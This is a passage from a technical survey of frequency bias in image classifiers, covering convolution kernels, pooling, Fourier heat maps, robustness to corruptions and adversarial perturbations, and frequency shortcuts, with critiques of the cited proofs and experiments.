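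Even so, *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) shows that the linear result has a direct consequence for robustness. If every Fourier coefficient of a perturbation has magnitude at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation can change the output of a linear classifier by at most $\varepsilon\sum_k|\hat\beta_k|$. The two-layer convolutional network minimises this sum, so no other linear classifier withstands larger perturbations of this kind on the training examples. By the same reasoning, the fully connected network is the most robust under an $\ell_2$ limit. Neither is optimal under the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit on pixels, which would require minimising the sum of the magnitudes of the classifier's pixel weights. At least in linear models, the architecture therefore helps determine which attacks a classifier resists.

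### Do small kernels push energy to high frequencies?

Practical CNNs rarely use full-width kernels. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue that small kernels make networks rely on high frequencies, and that attacks on these networks therefore produce high-frequency perturbations.

The paper's argument rests on the uncertainty principle, by which a pattern that occupies few pixels must spread over many frequencies. A full-width kernel can pass only the one-cycle wave, but a kernel three pixels wide has some of its energy at high frequencies, and smaller kernels spread further. The paper presents a theorem that shrinking the kernels of a linear network raises the share of $\beta$'s energy at high frequencies.

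The printed proof does not establish that. The uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the energy outside any band. The kernels (½, ½) and (½, −½) are the same size, but the first passes mainly low frequencies and the second mainly high ones, and each leaks equally into the other's range.

The step from one layer to several also fails. It relies on the low-frequency share of energy in a stack of kernels being at most the product of the individual kernels' shares, but blurring twice can violate this bound. On a row of four pixels, the kernel (½, ½) has half its energy at zero frequency. Applying it twice is equivalent to applying (¼, ½, ¼), which has two thirds of its energy there, above the bound of one quarter. The theorem also leaves out the final fully connected layer, which can amplify or suppress any frequency.

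Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, worked out what small kernels do in two-layer linear networks. They calculated the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a given $\beta$ on a row of $D$ pixels. For a kernel one pixel wide the cost is $2\sqrt D\,\|\beta\|_2$, so the bias is that of a fully connected network. For a full-width kernel it is $2\sum_k|\hat\beta_k|$, as before. For a kernel two pixels wide it is

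$$2\sqrt{D}\,\sqrt{\inf_{-1<\alpha<1}\ \sum_{k}\frac{|\hat\beta_k|^2}{1+\alpha\cos(2\pi k/D)}}$$

A positive $\alpha$ penalizes high frequencies more than low ones, and a negative $\alpha$ does the reverse. The network's $\alpha$ is whichever value suits the given $\beta$, so the formula does not inherently favor low or high frequencies.

The same holds for every kernel size. Reversing the sign of every second weight in each layer exchanges low and high frequencies (on a row with an even number of pixels) without changing the kernel width or the sum of squared weights. A high-frequency solution therefore needs exactly the same sum of squares as its low-frequency counterpart, so if training ends at one of them, the data must have determined which.

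*A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example of the data having this effect. When a two-layer linear network with a two-pixel kernel is trained on a single example, its $\beta$ becomes a filtered copy of that example. The filter is low-pass if the example's autocorrelation is positive, meaning that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and high-pass if it is negative. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually alike, so in this small case, widening the kernel from one pixel to two makes the network rely less on high frequencies.

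Small kernels also weaken the bias towards sparse spectra. By the bounds in Jagadeesan and colleagues, the minimum sum of squared weights needed to represent a function with a three-pixel kernel is at least 58% of that with a one-pixel kernel, so the bias stays fairly close to that of a fully connected network. Adding parallel kernels does not change this minimum when the image has one colour channel. The same seems to hold in some nonlinear networks. In ReLU networks trained to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, the sum of squared weights was about 4.95 with either one or eight 3×3 kernels. It was 10.6 with 1×1 kernels and 3.9 with 8×8 kernels.

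A weaker version of the small-kernel argument still holds. A small kernel cannot filter out high frequencies completely, so a network built from small kernels may easily learn fine detail that helps predict the label, though this needs to be tested by experiment.

### Planted signals in CIFAR-10

For each class in CIFAR-10, Ortega Caro and colleagues drew one random pattern within a ring of frequencies and added it to every training and test image of that class as an extra clue to the label. The low ring lay between 10% and 20% of the maximum frequency, the medium ring between 40% and 50%, and the high ring between 80% and 90%. They scaled the patterns to the energy of the images in each ring, so the multiplier for the high-frequency pattern was a thousandth of that for the low-frequency one.

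They then trained linear networks with one or three hidden layers. As a control they included locally connected networks, in which each unit sees only a small patch, as in a small-kernel convolution, but every position has its own weights. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, the journal version of the study, supply the accuracy without a planted signal:

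| Linear network | No signal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-kernel convolution, 1 hidden layer | 41.8% | 100% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Small-kernel convolution, 3 hidden layers | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Full-width convolution, 1 hidden layer | 39.8% | 100% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Full-width convolution, 3 hidden layers | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected, 1 hidden layer | 40.7% | 100% | 44.4% | 46.2% |
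| Locally connected, 3 hidden layers | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |

A fully connected network with three hidden layers reached 41.2% in the high band. It can compute every function that the small-kernel network can, so the 57-point gap between them comes from training. The locally connected networks show that small patches alone account for little of this gap. The large effect occurs only when small kernels, shared weights and depth are combined.

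These results show that a deep small-kernel network finds medium- and high-frequency signals that the others miss. They don't show that small-kernel networks prefer high frequencies to low ones, because every network learned the low-frequency signal perfectly. One could measure a preference by planting two signals that indicate different classes and checking which one determines the network's prediction. The theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues may not apply here, since it describes networks that have separated their training data. The full-width networks probably had not done so, because they hardly improved on their baseline.

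Another version of the test bears on sparsity. The researchers scattered the signal at random over 20% or 10% of all Fourier coefficients, keeping the strength per coefficient the same:

| Network | No signal | 20% of coefficients | 10% of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear | 40.8% | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Full-width convolution, linear | 41.8% | 70.3% | 79.6% |
| Small-kernel convolution, linear | 41.8% | 97.3% | 92.3% |
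| Fully connected, ReLU | 48.5% | 59.6% | 54.9% |
| Full-width convolution, ReLU | 52.4% | 79.5% | 87.2% |
| Small-kernel convolution, ReLU | 56.7% | 98.8% | 97.8% |

Halving the number of coefficients removes half of the signal, and the fully connected networks did worse, as expected. The full-width networks did better, which fits a bias towards sparse spectra and suggests that this bias extends to ReLU networks, though that hasn't been proved. But sparsity can't explain why the small-kernel networks did best of all, because in the linear theory their bias towards sparse spectra is weaker than that of full-width networks.

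The trained weights were consistent with the results from the planted signals. On grey CIFAR-10 images, the share of the weights' energy at high frequencies fell as the kernel grew from 3 pixels to 32, more clearly with three hidden layers than with one. PGD perturbations against small-kernel networks also had more high-frequency energy than those against full-width or locally connected networks. However, the spectra of the weights and perturbations were only weakly related across the linear models, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.35.

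On MNIST the architectures did not differ in this way. Caro and colleagues found that FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) was also an exception, while CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) followed the pattern. They attribute the exceptions to a lack of useful high-frequency information in those datasets. If that is right, the architecture lets a network use fine detail, but whether it does depends on whether that detail is useful in the data.

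### Vision transformers and overall susceptibility

If convolution causes the high-frequency perturbations, networks with little convolution should have fewer of them. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide. The ViTs reached about 80% accuracy, so the researchers stopped training a standard CNN, ResNet-18, at about the same accuracy for comparison. The perturbations of all three ViTs had more of their energy at low frequencies than those of the CNN, and larger patches led to lower-frequency perturbations.

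A ViT still contains one operation much like a convolution, because it applies the same weights to every patch when it turns patches into lists of numbers. Giving each patch its own weights lowered the perturbation frequencies further. This is better evidence than the comparison with ResNet-18, because the two ViTs differ in only one layer. On ImageNet, Caro and colleagues again found the highest-frequency perturbations in pure CNNs, followed by CNN-ViT hybrids and then ViTs.

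None of this made the networks hard to attack. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel, PGD succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every network in the study, including the ViTs. Changing the architecture changed the kind of perturbation that works but didn't remove the vulnerability, which counts against the idea that reliance on high frequencies is its main cause. However, because the attack nearly always succeeded, these results can't be used to rank the networks by robustness. A smaller limit might have revealed a difference.

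### Why a single wave can disturb a CNN

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, explain a different feature of CNNs, their sensitivity to single Fourier waves. Suppose that images wrap round at their borders and that the layers are linear convolutions that move one pixel at a time. Each layer then multiplies every wave by some gain and never turns one frequency into another. (With several colour channels, the layer can also mix the channels at each frequency.)

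The energy gain of a perturbation made of several waves is a weighted average of their separate gains, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Among perturbations of equal $\ell_2$ size, the single wave with the largest gain therefore disturbs the final layer's values the most. Small differences between waves compound with depth. If each of ten layers amplifies one wave by a factor of 1.5 and leaves another unchanged, the first ends up 58 times stronger relative to the second. The proof also allows for normalisation layers and shortcuts around a stack of layers.

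A small kernel's response changes slowly with frequency, so a network that is sensitive to one wave is usually also sensitive to waves of nearby frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato confirmed this by training 3×3 kernels to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave.

The proofs stop at linear networks, so the researchers tested real ones by adding the same wave to every image and counting how many predicted labels changed:

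| Perturbation, limit 10/255 | Labels changed, four CNNs on CIFAR-10 | Labels changed, four CNNs on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 5.0–8.1% | 8.2–11.5% |
| One wave | 50.7–82.3% | 34.6–49.7% |
| Best precomputed universal perturbation for each network | not tested | 45.5–64.8% |

A universal perturbation is one pattern that an attacker optimises to work on many images. On ImageNet, a single wave came fairly close to being as effective as these patterns, though the researchers chose only its frequency and used the same wave for all four networks. Changing a single pixel as far as its range allows fooled almost none of the networks. On a CIFAR-10 image, that change has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 1 per colour channel, comparable to about 0.9 for the wave. In most tests, a fully connected ReLU network had no similar weaknesses, which supports the view that convolution causes them.

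On ImageNet, the most damaging waves were in the middle of the spectrum, and the networks were relatively robust to the highest frequencies. CNNs of these kinds consist largely of small kernels, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that small kernels generally push networks toward high frequencies.

When a convolution shrinks the image by keeping only every $s$-th value, several input waves become indistinguishable in its output, and the most sensitive direction can be a combination of those waves. The proof extends to average pooling with the same qualification. It does not cover max pooling, which Tsuzuku and Sato suggest made two of their CNNs harder to fool.

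### Pooling and neural anisotropy directions

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, found that pooling makes some frequencies much harder to learn than others. They generated grey images 32 pixels square by the rule

$$x=\epsilon\,y\,v+w$$

where $y=\pm1$ is the label, $v$ is a Fourier wave of unit length and $w$ is random noise in every direction except $v$. Measuring the amount of $v$ in an image gives the label without error, so a weighted sum of pixels solves the task perfectly. The difficulty is to find $v$. In the main test $\epsilon$ was 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 in each of the other 1,023 directions, so a typical noise vector was about 96 times as long as the signal.

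The researchers built one such dataset for each wave and trained on 10,000 images at a time. Logistic regression, a single layer of weights, succeeded for every wave. Modern CNNs, including ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, succeeded only for some. The CNNs reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images for every wave, so where they failed, they had memorised the noise.

To see how pooling contributes, take a row of $D$ pixels and pool it by a factor $S$, which leaves $M=D/S$ values. Pooling first blurs the row, multiplying the coefficient $\hat x[k]$ by $\hat m[k]$, and then keeps every $S$-th value. The output has the coefficients

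$$\hat z[t]=\frac{1}{\sqrt S}\sum_{k=0}^{S-1}\hat m[kM+t]\,\hat x[kM+t]$$

with positions counted round the spectrum. Each output coefficient is a sum of $S$ input coefficients spaced $M$ apart. This is aliasing written as a formula: after pooling, nothing can tell those $S$ contributions apart.

If the label depends on coefficient $\ell$ and the others hold noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise from the $S-1$ aliases lands on top of the signal. The theorem in the paper gives the best accuracy that any classifier can reach after pooling:

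$$1-Q\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\,\gamma}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),\qquad \gamma^2=\frac{S\,E_\ell}{E_{\ell+M}+E_{\ell+2M}+\dots+E_{\ell+(S-1)M}}$$

Here $E_k=|\hat m[k]|^2$ is the fraction of coefficient $k$'s energy that remains after the blur, $Q(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $a$, and $\gamma^2$ is a squared signal-to-noise factor. Later layers cannot beat this limit, however complex they are.

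Take average pooling by four on a row of 128 pixels, so that $M=32$. A wave that advances by an angle $\omega$ per pixel keeps a fraction $\sin^2(2\omega)/\big(16\sin^2(\omega/2)\big)$ of its energy in the blur. Coefficients 16, 48, 80 and 112 all land on output coefficient 16:

| Input coefficient | Angle per pixel | Energy kept by the blur |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | π/4 | 0.427 |
| 48 | 3π/4 | 0.073 |
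| 80 | 5π/4 | 0.073 |
| 112 | 7π/4 | 0.427 |

For a signal at π/4 and one at 3π/4, the formula gives

$$\gamma^2=\frac{4\times0.427}{0.073+0.073+0.427}\approx3.0,\qquad \gamma^2=\frac{4\times0.073}{0.073+0.427+0.427}\approx0.3$$

With $\epsilon=1$ and $\sigma=3$, the best possible accuracy is 66% at π/4 and 55% at 3π/4, where guessing gives 50%.

The factor $S$ in $\gamma^2$ appears to be a mistake, because $1/\sqrt S$ multiplies both signal and noise in the pooling equation and should cancel. Without it, the squared factors are 0.74 and 0.08, and the accuracies are 58% and 53%. Either way, $\gamma^2$ is about 9.4 times as large for the lower frequency. The calculation also treats the four coefficients as independent, but in a real-valued image 112 is the mirror of 16 and 80 is the mirror of 48, so the figures for these two waves are only a guide.

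The limit applies to a signal that goes straight into a linear pooling layer. A convolution before the pooling could remove the interfering waves, so in principle no frequency would be at a disadvantage. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that the network still learns some frequencies faster than others. In a linear model with an adjustable filter, a pooling layer and a final layer, the signal's effect on the filter during training is proportional to $|\hat m[\ell]|^2$. In the example, this effect is 5.8 times weaker at 3π/4 than at π/4, while the strongest noise limits the step size equally for both. The network can therefore learn the higher-frequency wave, but takes much longer to do so.

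The proofs cover only linear pooling, so the evidence for real CNNs is experimental. The researchers removed all the pooling layers and adjusted the fully connected layers to fit. Performance evened out across frequencies and test accuracy rose, even though the networks now had more weights to memorise noise with. Since little else changed, this is strong evidence that pooling causes much of the unevenness, at least on these artificial datasets.

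Single waves do not always best describe what a CNN learns easily. The paper defines an architecture's neural anisotropy directions (NADs) as a set of perpendicular image patterns, ranked by how readily the network separates data along them. The researchers estimate them without training, by drawing random weights many times, calculating how the output changes with each pixel, and finding the patterns along which this gradient is largest on average. In the linear pooling model the NADs are single waves, ranked by $|\hat m[\ell]|^2$. In ResNet-18 each of the first few NADs combines several separate frequencies, resembling the combinations of aliased waves in Tsuzuku and Sato's theory. DenseNet-121's NADs are not ordered from low to high frequency. When the researchers repeated the test with NADs in place of Fourier waves, accuracy fell steadily down the ranking, whereas it had not fallen steadily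 with frequency.

The ranking also affects what a network learns from photographs. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the content of each CIFAR-10 training image along two neighbouring NADs with small values that encoded the image's class, then tested a ResNet-18 on unmodified images. Accuracy was very low when the two NADs were at the top of the ranking, because the network had learned little besides the code, but almost as high as usual when they were at the bottom.

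In the other test, they reversed the order of the NADs within every image, so that the content along the first direction moved to the last. This rotates the data without losing information. The CNNs still fitted the training set almost perfectly but were much less accurate on test images. These architectures do well on photographs partly because the directions they learn first are the useful ones, so changing a network's frequency preferences to make it more robust may reduce its accuracy on ordinary images.

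## Tests that remove or disturb one frequency band at a time

Architecture and training data together determine which frequencies a network learns easily. To find out which ones a trained network uses, researchers change its input one band at a time and count the errors. They either filter the band out of the test images or add noise confined to it. Both tests need only the network's outputs, so they work for CNNs and ViTs.

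It is tempting to treat the two tests as measures of the same thing, but even a linear classifier shows that they can disagree. Its output is a sum over waves, in which each wave contributes its weight times the amount of it in the image. Filtering deletes that product, whereas noise adds the weight times the amount of noise. In the fully trained linear model described earlier, for example, the checkerboard has 23 times the weight of the one-cycle wave because it varies 23 times less across photographs:

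| Wave | Weight | Typical amount in a photograph | Change in output when filtered out | Change in output per unit of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle | 1 | 23 | 23 | 1 |
| Checkerboard | 23 | 1 | 23 | 23 |
| A wave missing from all training images | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Filtering shows that the model depends equally on the one-cycle wave and the checkerboard, and not at all on the missing wave. Noise makes the missing wave look as important as the one-cycle wave, and the checkerboard look 23 times as important as either. Gradient descent changes a linear model only along directions in which the training images vary, so the weight on the missing wave keeps its random starting value.

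A network's sensitivity to a frequency band does not prove that it relies on that band. In *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained MobileNetV1, a small CNN, on ImageNet pictures that contained only frequencies up to 15 cycles. It classified 58.6% of such pictures correctly, but a PGD attack aimed at the higher frequencies, which were absent from its training images, reduced this to 0.0%. The attack leaks some energy into other bands, so the separation was imperfect.

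### Accuracy on filtered images

Filtering has a different weakness, which is that filtered images look unlike anything in the training set. A network may fail on them because it needed the missing band or because the input is unfamiliar. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary MobileNetV1, which scores 73.2% on complete images, with copies trained from scratch on each filtered version of ImageNet:

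| Frequencies kept (cycles per image) | Ordinary network | Network trained on the same band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–65 | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| 0–25 | 29.3% | 66.5% |
| 0–10 | 4.6% | 52.0% |
| 5 and above | 57.1% | 72.5% |
| 25 and above | 4.3% | 70.6% |
| 65 and above | 0.4% | 65.2% |
| 105–120 | 0.1% | 52.8% |

Frequencies above 25 cycles contain nearly everything needed to classify the pictures, although the ordinary network's score alone might suggest that they are almost useless without the rest. The retrained networks' scores measure how much information a band holds, not how much an ordinary network uses. The ordinary network's score drops both because it relies on the missing band and because the input is strange to it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

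Each of the eight 15-cycle-wide bands, from 0–15 to 105–120, supported an accuracy between 52.8% and 59.8%, so the bands are highly redundant. However, they are not equally informative for their size. The ring from 90 to 105 cycles contains about 13 times as many waves as the disc from 0 to 15, yet it gave slightly lower accuracy.

In earlier work, Yin and colleagues also trained and tested ImageNet models on the same kind of filtered image, using extreme filters. The models stayed above 30% accuracy on low-pass filtered pictures that look like blobs of colour, and reached about 50% on high-pass filtered pictures that people can barely see until someone rescales the contrast. These results also measure available information, so they show that a network could classify photographs by detail that people can barely see, but not that an ordinary network does.

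Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) provide more direct evidence in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split CIFAR-10 test images into low- and high-frequency parts at a radius of 12 cycles and showed both to an ordinarily trained ResNet-18. In eight published examples, the network labelled the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part wrongly, although the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original. The examples show that this can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it does because the researchers selected them.

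The same study tested which frequencies help a network generalise to new images. A network trained only on frequencies up to 16 cycles scored 77.1% on complete test images. One trained only on frequencies above 8 cycles fitted 98% of its training images but scored 9.2% on complete test images, where guessing gives 10%. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that low frequencies generalise much better. But the comparison is unfair to high frequencies, because the complete images added strong low-frequency content that the second network had never been trained on, and only a little extra detail for the first. When Zhang and colleagues tested high-pass networks on high-pass images, accuracy was close to normal, although they used a different dataset.

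A better-controlled experiment in the 2020 study compared true labels with randomly shuffled ones. During training, the researchers repeatedly tested each network on low-pass copies of its training images. With true labels, the network recognised about 40% of the copies limited to 4 cycles after one pass through the data. With shuffled labels, it barely learned to recognise them, even after 300 passes. Shuffling breaks the link between coarse layout and label, so the network must memorise individual pictures, and fine detail helps tell them apart. The usual preference for low image frequencies therefore depends partly on the labels.

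Wang, Wu and colleagues also derive a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose people give an image and its low-pass copy the same label, but the network gives them different ones. The network must then be wrong about at least one of them. If the copy lies within the attacker's limit, the network can't be both accurate and robust on that image. The argument is valid, but the copy is rarely that close to the image. By a rough estimate from the power law for photographs, removing everything above 12 cycles moves a CIFAR-10 image of ordinary contrast by an $\ell_2$ distance of about 3, while an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 1.7. The argument therefore explains few failures under standard attacks.

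Narrower filters make the input less unusual. *Anatomy of a failure*, a 2026 study of deep vision in scientific domains, removes one of seven octaves at a time, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles. It measures how far the network's output probabilities shift, which reveals changes too small to alter the predicted label. Other researchers use gradient descent to learn which parts of the spectrum a network does not need.

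### How to make a Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues turned the noise test into a picture called the Fourier heat map. It has one cell for each wave, arranged like a spectrum with the lowest frequencies at the centre. To fill in cell $(i,j)$:

1. Construct the wave $U_{i,j}$, whose spectrum is zero except at $(i,j)$ and its mirror position, and scale it so that its squared pixel values add up to 1. On the four-by-four grid, the horizontal one-cycle wave is 0.35, 0, −0.35, 0 in every row.
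2. Choose a strength $v$ and add the wave to a test image $X$, with a random sign $r=\pm1$, treating each colour channel independently:

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

3. Classify the result, repeat this for many images, and colour the cell according to the error rate.

The CIFAR-10 tests used a perturbation norm of $v=4$ and 1,000 test images. This changes a typical pixel in a 1,024-pixel image by 0.125, or 32/255, which is four times the usual limit for adversarial perturbations. The ImageNet tests used $v=15.7$, or about 18/255 per pixel. The heat maps therefore measure resistance to visible patterns that were chosen without regard to the network's weaknesses. The main ImageNet maps show only the central 63 by 63 cells, about 8% of the spectrum.

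The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors when any but the lowest frequencies were disturbed. Yin and colleagues compared it with two others, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise and one trained adversarially. Both of these were much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the very lowest. A separate test used random noise of norm 8. When this noise occupied only the three-by-three block of lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others. With high-frequency noise, the ordinary network did far worse.

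Researchers still use the method, partly because it shows drops in accuracy that an average would hide. *FastDINOv2* (2025), which describes a faster way to train a ViT without labels, reports fewer errors over much of the heat map but more in the mid-to-high range. Summary figures are harder to compare between papers because definitions of "low-frequency" differ. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) includes the 145 cells with $|i|+|j|\le8$, whereas the block in the test just described has nine.

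Noise can also fill a whole frequency band instead of a single wave. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured which frequencies two image-and-text models were most sensitive to, then added band-limited noise of equal strength to photographs. The noise did the most damage at the frequencies where the models were most sensitive. In *The Shape of Events*, a model trained to imitate another that receives only changes in brightness was more robust than its comparison model, mainly to high-frequency noise. Critical-band masking, a method from research on human vision, varies both the strength and the frequency of the noise.

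### The trade-off between noise and fog

The heat maps were meant to explain a puzzling result in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both improved accuracy on images with noise and many kinds of blur, but reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. On the most severe contrast corruption, adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.66% to 55.29%.

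Yin and colleagues subtracted clean images from their corrupted versions and took the spectrum of the difference. For fog and contrast, it was concentrated at low frequencies. Noise and many blurs had a larger share of their energy at high frequencies. If noisy or adversarial training shifts a network's reliance towards low frequencies, it should help with the second group and hurt with the first. To test this, they also trained networks behind a fixed filter, which changes directly which frequencies are available. Accuracies under corruption are averages over five levels of severity:

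| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 67.7% | 56.8% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Gaussian noise in training | 93.7% | 92.3% | 80.5% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| Low-pass filter | 92.4% | 74.5% | 87.7% | 81.9% | 69.2% |
| High-pass filter | 93.8% | 53.7% | 47.4% | 88.1% | 78.1% |
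| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 76.2% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

The low-pass network is the best evidence for the explanation, because it was trained without noise or attacks yet has the same pattern of gains and losses as the two networks trained with them. The high-pass filter supports the explanation less strongly on CIFAR-10, where it lowered accuracy under every corruption, though most under noise and blur. On ImageNet, a mild high-pass filter raised accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on low-contrast images from 44.5% to 49.1%, but made noise more harmful. Here, changing the available frequencies changed the network's weaknesses in the predicted direction, so the link is more than a correlation, at least for corruptions.

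The trade-off isn't inevitable. AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of image transformations, improved accuracy under all but one of the 15 corruptions, even after the researchers removed its brightness and contrast changes. Its ImageNet heat map had the largest robust area of the three they compared, but AutoAugment still did worse than ordinary training at some frequencies.

Corruption scores can also depend on details unrelated to the intended corruption. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet model trained with noise under severe Gaussian noise. It scored 57% when they added the noise directly and 10% on the benchmark's published files, which differ only in barely visible compression.

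### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

If a corruption's spectrum determined its effect, training on noise with the same spectrum should protect against it. Yin and colleagues tested this with fog. They made "fog noise" by adding together waves, each with a random strength scaled to its typical strength in the fog corruption, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with this noise.

The network handled fog worse than one trained ordinarily. Its accuracy was 90.9% at the mildest severity, compared with the ordinary network's 96.1%, and 46.3% at the highest severity, compared with 74.3%. Its heat map showed improved robustness to low-frequency waves, which would have led a reader to predict that it would handle fog better.

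Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to disregard high frequencies more easily than low ones because photographs hold so much of their information at low frequencies. This fits the filtering results, but another explanation is that a spectrum of magnitudes doesn't capture every difference between corruptions. Fog noise and fog have the same average strength at each frequency, but the waves in fog noise are independent, while those in fog line up into banks of haze. Fog also fades the picture underneath. A heat map is similarly limited because it shows the effect of only one wave at a time. The effects of separate waves add up in a linear model but need not do so in a network with nonlinear layers, so robustness to each wave separately does not guarantee robustness to a particular combination.

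The counterexample limits the results with filters but doesn't overturn them. A corruption's spectrum is a clue to which networks will be robust to it, but it can't replace a test on the corruption itself.

### When low and high frequencies suggest different labels

Removing or disturbing one band doesn't show which band determines the prediction when two bands favor different classes. Zhang and colleagues looked for such conflicts in ImageNet's spider images. Networks given only the low frequencies assigned several species to a single class, then switched to the correct class as higher frequencies were restored. Zhang and colleagues conclude that high frequencies dominate in a conflict.

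A simpler explanation is that the frequency bands did not conflict. Spider species look alike when blurred, so the network classified the image as one of them, and the restored detail then allowed it to distinguish between them. A real conflict requires an image in which each band clearly indicates a different class.

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, made 1,200 images, each combining the lowest 30% of frequencies from one photograph with the highest 70% from another of a different class. They showed these to models that answer questions about pictures. Among the answers that matched either photograph, the share matching the low-frequency one was 34.5% for InternVL-Chat 1.1 and 52.4% for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, so the first model favours high frequencies and the second is nearly balanced. Rewording the question changed these figures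 by only a few percentage points. The figures also depend on the 30% cutoff, because moving it would give one photograph more of the spectrum.

People looking at a hybrid image, which combines a detailed photograph with a blurred one, see the detailed photograph from close up and the blurred one from far away. *CNNs and Transformers Perceive Hybrid Images Similar to Humans* (2022) tested vision models on 63,000 combinations of fruit pictures and found that their predictions broadly matched human perception. There may therefore be no general answer to which frequency band prevails.

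A related test uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) argues that this method needs re-examination because the images separate the two cues imperfectly. A Fourier filter separates frequencies exactly, but a sharp outline contains both low and high frequencies, so a preference for high frequencies is not the same as a preference for texture.

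### Frequency shortcuts

A network may rely on a few frequencies to recognize one class, and averages over all classes can hide this. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) call such a set of frequencies a shortcut, or more fully a frequency shortcut. They began with four artificial datasets, each containing one class confined to a single quarter of the spectrum. A ResNet-18 learned that class first every time, even when it occupied the highest quarter. The frequencies a classifier learns first therefore depend on which ones distinguish the classes, and they can be high.

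One experiment used photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Researchers removed one frequency at a time from all the images of a class, recorded how much the loss rose, and kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised it most. They then filtered every test image to keep only these frequencies. With only the zebra frequencies left, the network still recognised 80% of zebras and labelled 11.8% of the other images as zebras, up from 0.2% before filtering. It also classified a person in zebra-striped clothes as a zebra.

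Ranking frequencies one at a time has a flaw. If two waves supply the same clue, removing either leaves the other in place, so neither seems important. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, instead tested random combinations of frequency patches, kept those that gave the lowest loss, and repeated the search within them using smaller patches. The final sets again held about 5% of the spectrum:

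| Class | Recognised with all frequencies | With 5%, ranked singly | With 5%, searched jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 96% | 80% | 70% |
| Container ship | 94% | 54% | 76% |
| Airliner | 96% | 8% | 88% |
| Ox | 92% | 2% | 90% |
| Wagon | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The joint search found strong shortcuts for airliners and oxen that the earlier method had missed. But a high score shows only that a set of frequencies is sufficient, and the network may use other information when it is available. The chosen class could also be the network's default answer for strange images. In the 2023 study, a network trained on images with altered textures recognised 98% of Siamese cats from the 5% of frequencies selected for that class, but it also labelled 55% of the other images as Siamese cats. Testing random sets of frequencies of the same size would be a useful control.

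The evidence that shortcuts harm recognition on other kinds of images is mixed. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues tested their networks on drawings, toys and paintings of related classes, with horses in place of zebras. The ResNet-18 scored 2.9% on horses, compared with an average of 37% across all classes. But the test counted a horse as correct only if the network called it a zebra, and "ox", another of the ten options, is also a plausible answer.

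In the 2025 study, networks tested on all 1,000 ImageNet classes recognised classes with shortcuts better than other classes, both on ordinary photographs and under corruption. They recognised classes with shortcuts less well than others in cartoons, paintings and other renditions, which lack the original textures. Networks were also more accurate on classes with shortcuts under a one-step gradient attack with a limit of 4/255, and Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio suggest that shortcuts can make a model more robust. However, these classes were easier to begin with, which could explain their advantage, and a one-step attack is a weak test of robustness.

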